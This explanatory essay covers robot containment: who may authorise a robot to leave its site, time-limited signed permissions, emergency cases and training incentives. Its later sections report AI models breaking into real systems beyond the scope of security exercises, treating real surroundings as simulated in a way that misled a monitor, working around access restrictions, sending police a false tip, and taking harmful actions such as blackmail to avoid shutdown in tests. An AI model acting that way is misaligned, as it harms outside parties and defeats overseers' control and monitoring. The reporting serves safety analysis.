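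On balance, training is worth having as a second layer, but it should not justify a weaker fence. A company should not count training in a safety calculation until it has measured, in simulation or on a closed site, how often the agent leaves with the fence switched off. On the street, the company can log every move the fence blocks. If blocked moves rose after a software update, the company would have a warning, before any robot got out, that the agent's behaviour had changed.

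## When a robot may cross a boundary, and on whose authority

An agent trained to stay inside a boundary will sometimes have good reason to cross it. For example, a home robot that must not go out alone may still be useful for carrying a bag to the car, if the right person asks.

### Limits and permissions

A spatial limit concerns only a place, so software can store it as coordinates and check it by calculating a distance. A permission is a decision by someone with authority over the robot or the place, and it covers a particular robot, destination, time and purpose. For example, a robot may go through the back door at noon because its owner wants the washing brought in, but not five minutes later when a visitor wants to see it walk on grass.

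A geofence cannot distinguish between these two requests, because the distance to the boundary is the same whoever is asking, but it can enforce the owner's decision. When the owner approves the trip, the robot loads a larger keep-in fence that includes the washing line, then goes back to the original fence half an hour later. The robot never crosses a boundary that is in force, because an authorised person has already moved the boundary.

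### Who can grant permission

Leaving one place usually means entering another, so a trip often needs consent from more than one person.

| Person | Can allow | Cannot allow |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or operating company | The robot to leave its usual area | Entry to someone else's property |
| Occupier of the destination | Entry to that property | The robot to leave its own site |
| City or road authority | Use of pavements and crossings | Entry to private land |
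| Remote supervisor | Whatever the owner or company has delegated | An extension of the supervisor's own powers |
| Guest, customer or child | Errands inside the existing area | Any larger area |

A passer-by cannot give a robot permission to cross a boundary, but should be able to make it stop. Shrinking a robot's area should take less authority than enlarging it, because a needless stop only delays a delivery, while a robot that follows the wrong person may disappear. Similarly, California's emergency messages to driverless cars can close an area but not open one. A passer-by's stop should lapse after a minute or two unless the supervisor extends it, because otherwise a stranger could hold a robot on the pavement all afternoon.

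Whoever sends a robot off its authorised site should expect to answer for what it does there, though the law has not settled who is liable. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, asks whether an injury would be the fault of the user who gave the command, the maker of the robot's body or the company that trained the model, and notes that product-liability and consumer law is untested in such cases. A record of who approved each trip would at least identify the user.

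### How long it lasts and how the robot checks it

Permission to leave the site should expire automatically, but it must last long enough for the robot to return. A robot that walks at 0.5 metres a second needs almost seven minutes to return from a house 200 metres away. If its permission ends at 3 p.m. and it starts back at 2:58, it will be off its site without permission for most of the journey. The software should therefore make it leave the house by 2:53.

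Very short permissions lead to frequent requests, and an owner who receives ten a day will soon approve them without reading them. A standing permission is better for regular errands, such as taking the bins out on Thursdays between 7 and 7:30 a.m. The permission needs a review date, because the neighbour whose drive the robot crosses may move away.

For a trip to a neighbour's house, the check could work like this:

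1. The robot sends its owner's phone a request that names the place, the purpose and the time needed.
2. The owner unlocks the phone and approves, and the phone adds a digital signature.
3. The neighbour approves entry in the same way.
4. A program outside the AI model checks both signatures, the robot's serial number and the expiry time, and confirms that each person had authority over what they approved.
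5. If everything matches, that program loads the larger boundary and starts a timer that will restore the old one.

Barez reports that researchers have talked AI-controlled robots into hazardous actions, so the program in the fourth step, like the safety controller, should run outside the model.

Without a network connection, the robot can still check a signature but cannot learn that the owner has changed their mind, which is another reason to keep permissions short-lived. A spoken instruction is weaker evidence than a signature, since the robot may not be able to tell the owner's voice from a guest's or a television. Speech is good enough for an errand in the kitchen but not for a trip down the street. Some owners, particularly older ones, won't want to approve things on a phone. A button on a key fob or a relative with delegated authority may work better for them.

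### Four cases

If a stranger tells a delivery robot to follow them, the robot should stay on its route. Even a good reason does not give the stranger authority over the robot, but it may be useful to the supervisor. If someone says that the pavement ahead has flooded, for example, the robot should tell its supervisor, who can change the route. A police officer does have some authority, but the robot cannot verify that a person in uniform is an officer. It can safely obey an order to stop from anyone who looks like one, and leave the supervisor to confirm an order to go somewhere.

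*A resident sends a home robot to the neighbour's.* The resident may be the owner, a lodger or a child, but only the owner can approve the trip without delegated authority. The neighbour also has to agree, and an open front door doesn't count as agreement. If a small child opens the door, the robot should wait outside for an adult. It should leave as soon as the neighbour withdraws consent. A neighbour who is happy for a humanoid to bring soup may object to a company employee looking around the kitchen through its cameras. The permission should therefore specify whether a remote operator may take over. If it doesn't, the robot has to ask again before it accepts remote help.

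*A fire makes staying dangerous.* If only the robot is at risk, the danger is damage to property, which doesn't justify crossing a boundary. A humanoid on the stairs could also block people trying to get out. The owner can give the robot standing permission to walk to one spot in the garden when the smoke alarm sounds. If 10,000 homes each have one false alarm a year, the robots will make 10,000 unnecessary trips, so the spot has to be somewhere harmless. If there is no such spot, as may be the case for a tenth-floor flat, the better plan is for the robot to stay clear of the exits, call for help and tell firefighters who is still inside. A robot without any plan should do the same.

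*A child in the care of a home robot runs into the street.* On present evidence no home robot should look after a child, because the best-documented home humanoid did none of its chores autonomously in a newspaper's trial. But suppose one does, and the child runs at three metres a second from a front door ten metres from the road. The child reaches the road in 3.3 seconds, long before any parent could answer the robot's request to follow. A robot that sets off at the same moment at 1.7 metres a second is still more than four metres behind. It might then lead the child back, or it might fall on the child or make a driver swerve.

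The robot can help most by shouting, sounding an alarm, and ringing the parents and the emergency services, none of which requires it to leave its site. The parents could also authorise it in advance to go as far as the kerb, with its lights flashing, whenever a child in its care is outside, if the city allows robots on that pavement. Without that permission, it should stop at the boundary. A faster robot following this rule may some day fail to save a child it could have reached.

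### Whether a robot should ever leave without permission

The argument for an absolute rule can be set out in five premises:

1. The people responsible for a robot and for the places around it can decide in advance where it may go, including in emergencies they foresee.
2. In an emergency nobody foresaw, the robot can still raise the alarm and ask.
3. A robot that may leave on its own judgement will sometimes leave for an emergency that does not exist.
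4. People who want the robot outside can exploit any exception it makes for emergencies.
5. Across all the robots running the same software, mistaken and provoked exits do more harm than missed rescues.

It follows that a robot should never leave without authorisation.

The objection from rescue mainly challenges the fifth premise. A life matters far more than a trespass. Many legal systems excuse a person who enters someone else's land to save a life, and most people would condemn a babysitter who watched from the gate. The example of the child in the road also weakens the second premise, because an alarm may not bring anyone in time. It seems perverse to train a robot to stand still when it is physically able to help.

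One reply is that a babysitter's misjudgement affects one family, while a flaw in a robot's judgement affects every home that has the robot. Suppose 100,000 home robots each meet 100 situations a year that look a little like an emergency, such as a shout or a child running past the window. Suppose also that in 100 of those ten million situations, leaving would save someone. If the robots recognise 90% of these cases and misjudge 1% of the others, they will make 90 justified exits and about 100,000 mistaken ones. If one mistaken exit in 1,000 seriously injures somebody, the exception leads to about 100 serious injuries a year and 90 attempted rescues.

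These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the robots misjudged only one ordinary situation in 10,000, there would be about 1,000 mistaken exits and one serious injury, and the exception would be well worth making. The fifth premise therefore depends on how well robots judge situations, and better robots could make it false. Accuracy in ordinary situations would not fully rebut the fourth premise, because someone who wants to provoke an exit can choose a situation the robot is likely to misjudge.

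Authorising a rescue in advance partly solves this problem. Parents who permit the robot to go as far as the kerb for a rescue have accepted a known risk for a defined purpose, and the kerb limits how much harm a mistake can do. The permission doesn't cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, and in those the rule may prevent a rescue that was needed. That risk is worth accepting for now, because nobody has shown that a robot can recognise such emergencies with close to the required accuracy.

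### The Erbai video

A widely shared surveillance video seems to show robots leaving their site because another robot asked them to. A small robot called Erbai enters a showroom in Shanghai at night, asks a larger robot whether it is working overtime, and invites it home. Two robots follow at first, then others join until twelve have left.

Mein-MMO's *Go home* reports that both companies described the incident as an experiment. Erbai's developers had asked the other company for permission to "kidnap" its robots. They tasked Erbai with persuading the robots to follow and gave it a few simple commands, including "Go home!" The conversation was supposedly unscripted and produced by generative AI. Gulf News' *Caught on video* also reports that the other company agreed beforehand, but relays the companies' statement that the scene was not scripted or staged. Both can be true if the companies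 arranged the encounter and its goal and left only the wording open.

It is less clear why the robots moved. According to Gulf News, the showroom company said that Erbai had gained access to its robots' operating protocol and permissions. If so, the robots may have been responding only to commands, and the conversation may have had no effect. Neither article mentions an independent examination or a log. It is even uncertain who made Erbai, since Gulf News names Unitree while Mein-MMO refers only to a Chinese start-up. The video is weak evidence that one robot can persuade another to leave, and it gives no reason to think that the twelve left to pursue any goal of their own.

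The twelve robots' owner had agreed to the experiment, so they may not have been on an excursion. But nothing in either account suggests that they checked for that agreement, and they would presumably have followed Erbai without it. A robot should treat a request from another robot like one from a stranger. Another robot has no authority to grant permission, though it can deliver permission that the owner has signed.

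### What to train the robot to do

A robot should wait at a boundary because it can still cross later but cannot undo a crossing. The agent should therefore stop at its safety margin and send one clear request to someone with the authority to approve the crossing. If that person refuses or does not answer, the robot stays inside. It should not then ask a guest who seems more likely to agree.

The robot should also not look for a way around the restriction, such as trying the side gate, asking a visitor to carry it across, sending another robot, or deciding that the patio counts as part of the house. Someone decided that the robot should not be in that area, and any of these would defeat that decision just as walking through the front door would.

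Training will discourage this conduct unless the agent has an acceptable way to fail. In the earlier example, a delivery earned 20 points. If a blocked delivery earns nothing, the agent gains by crossing the boundary wherever its constraint fails to prevent it. If every request for help earns 20 points, the agent can collect them by asking at the first corner. The simulator can check whether a permitted route exists, so it can limit rewards for asking and giving up to cases where there isn't one.

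Once outside its authorised site, the robot should halt safely, report and accept retrieval. It should not finish its errand just because it is already outside. It should also not drive itself back, because if it left due to a wrong position estimate, it would be relying on the same estimate to return. It should move only as far as it must to clear the road or a doorway, within the fixed limit that the safety controller allows, and then wait for its supervisor.

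A robot that accepts retrieval does not move away from the recovery crew, resume its task or resist immobilisation. It may not be able to tell the crew from a thief, but a 60-kilogram machine that resists could hurt either. It should let itself be carried, keep reporting its position, and rely on the tracker and the lock for protection against theft.

### How software agents have behaved at boundaries

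The closest large body of evidence on this kind of conduct comes from software agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

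Anthropic identified recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify its actions. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This supports the third premise, because a robot with an errand across a boundary might interpret evidence in a similarly selective way and conclude that there was an emergency there.

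Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The Perm robot crossed its boundary in a similar way, through an open gate, but with much less reasoning. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, which suggests that it is worth stating permissions explicitly. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This single case is consistent with the point about giving an agent an acceptable way to fail.

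In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations.

More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or got around limits in their own browsing tool. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. They are at least as relevant to containment, because a robot at a boundary should not work around restrictions.

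Rules that list only what is forbidden can leave gaps. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". An owner who lists every place a robot may not go will leave similar gaps. A keep-in fence avoids them by making everywhere outside it off limits.

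### Training with reasons

In tests, models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions, in some cases to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attempt to train such behaviour out of a model, using fictional tests in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on examples in which the AI faced no temptation and gave users careful advice about their own dilemmas produced the same improvement. That data set was about a 28th the size of the largest set of examples of declining temptations.

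The result from the second data set is more encouraging because the data was so unlike the test. Training directly on cases resembling the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so it could hide a problem instead of solving it. A home robot that had learned to stop at the door, rather than to stay within the boundary, could pass its tests in the same way. It would probably help to teach the robot why the boundary exists, for instance that the neighbour has not agreed to a camera in the garden.

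Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, in which some kinds of training carried over and others did not. Lindsey's view suggests that a robot's maker should assume poor transfer until tests show otherwise.

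### What carries over to robots

The lessons apply best to the part of a robot that plans in language. If a similar model chooses a robot's errands, it may well discount inconvenient evidence about a boundary, and including reasons in its training may help. The lessons also apply to reporting. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. A robot that reports an excursion should therefore send its position record and camera images along with its explanation.

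The lessons apply much less to the networks that move the wheels or legs, which may not process reasons at all. The percentages can't be used as rates for a robot carrying shopping, because the security exercises told models to attack something with the usual safeguards switched off, and the fictional tests were built to tempt them. Kutasov and colleagues found that safety training based on conversations had not prepared models for using software tools, and moving from tools to a body is presumably at least as big a change.

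Robots also do most of their training in simulation, so a particular concern is that they may treat a real situation as simulated. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and calls it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". A robot should follow the same rule in a test house and on a street.

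A robot's behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour on the street. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A home robot that infers that a test is about fetching things quickly might treat the boundary as irrelevant.

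The direction of that gap was reassuring, but relying on it would be rash, because Anthropic saw no sign in its own pre-release tests of misbehaviour as severe as the September incidents. A reasonable test for a robot would use one open doorway and one errand beyond it, and change only the permission, which could be valid, expired, issued to another robot, or spoken by a guest. If the robot stayed inside in all 300 independent trials without a valid permission, its maker could be 95% confident that it crosses in fewer than about 1% of such cases, though only for doorways and errands like those tested.
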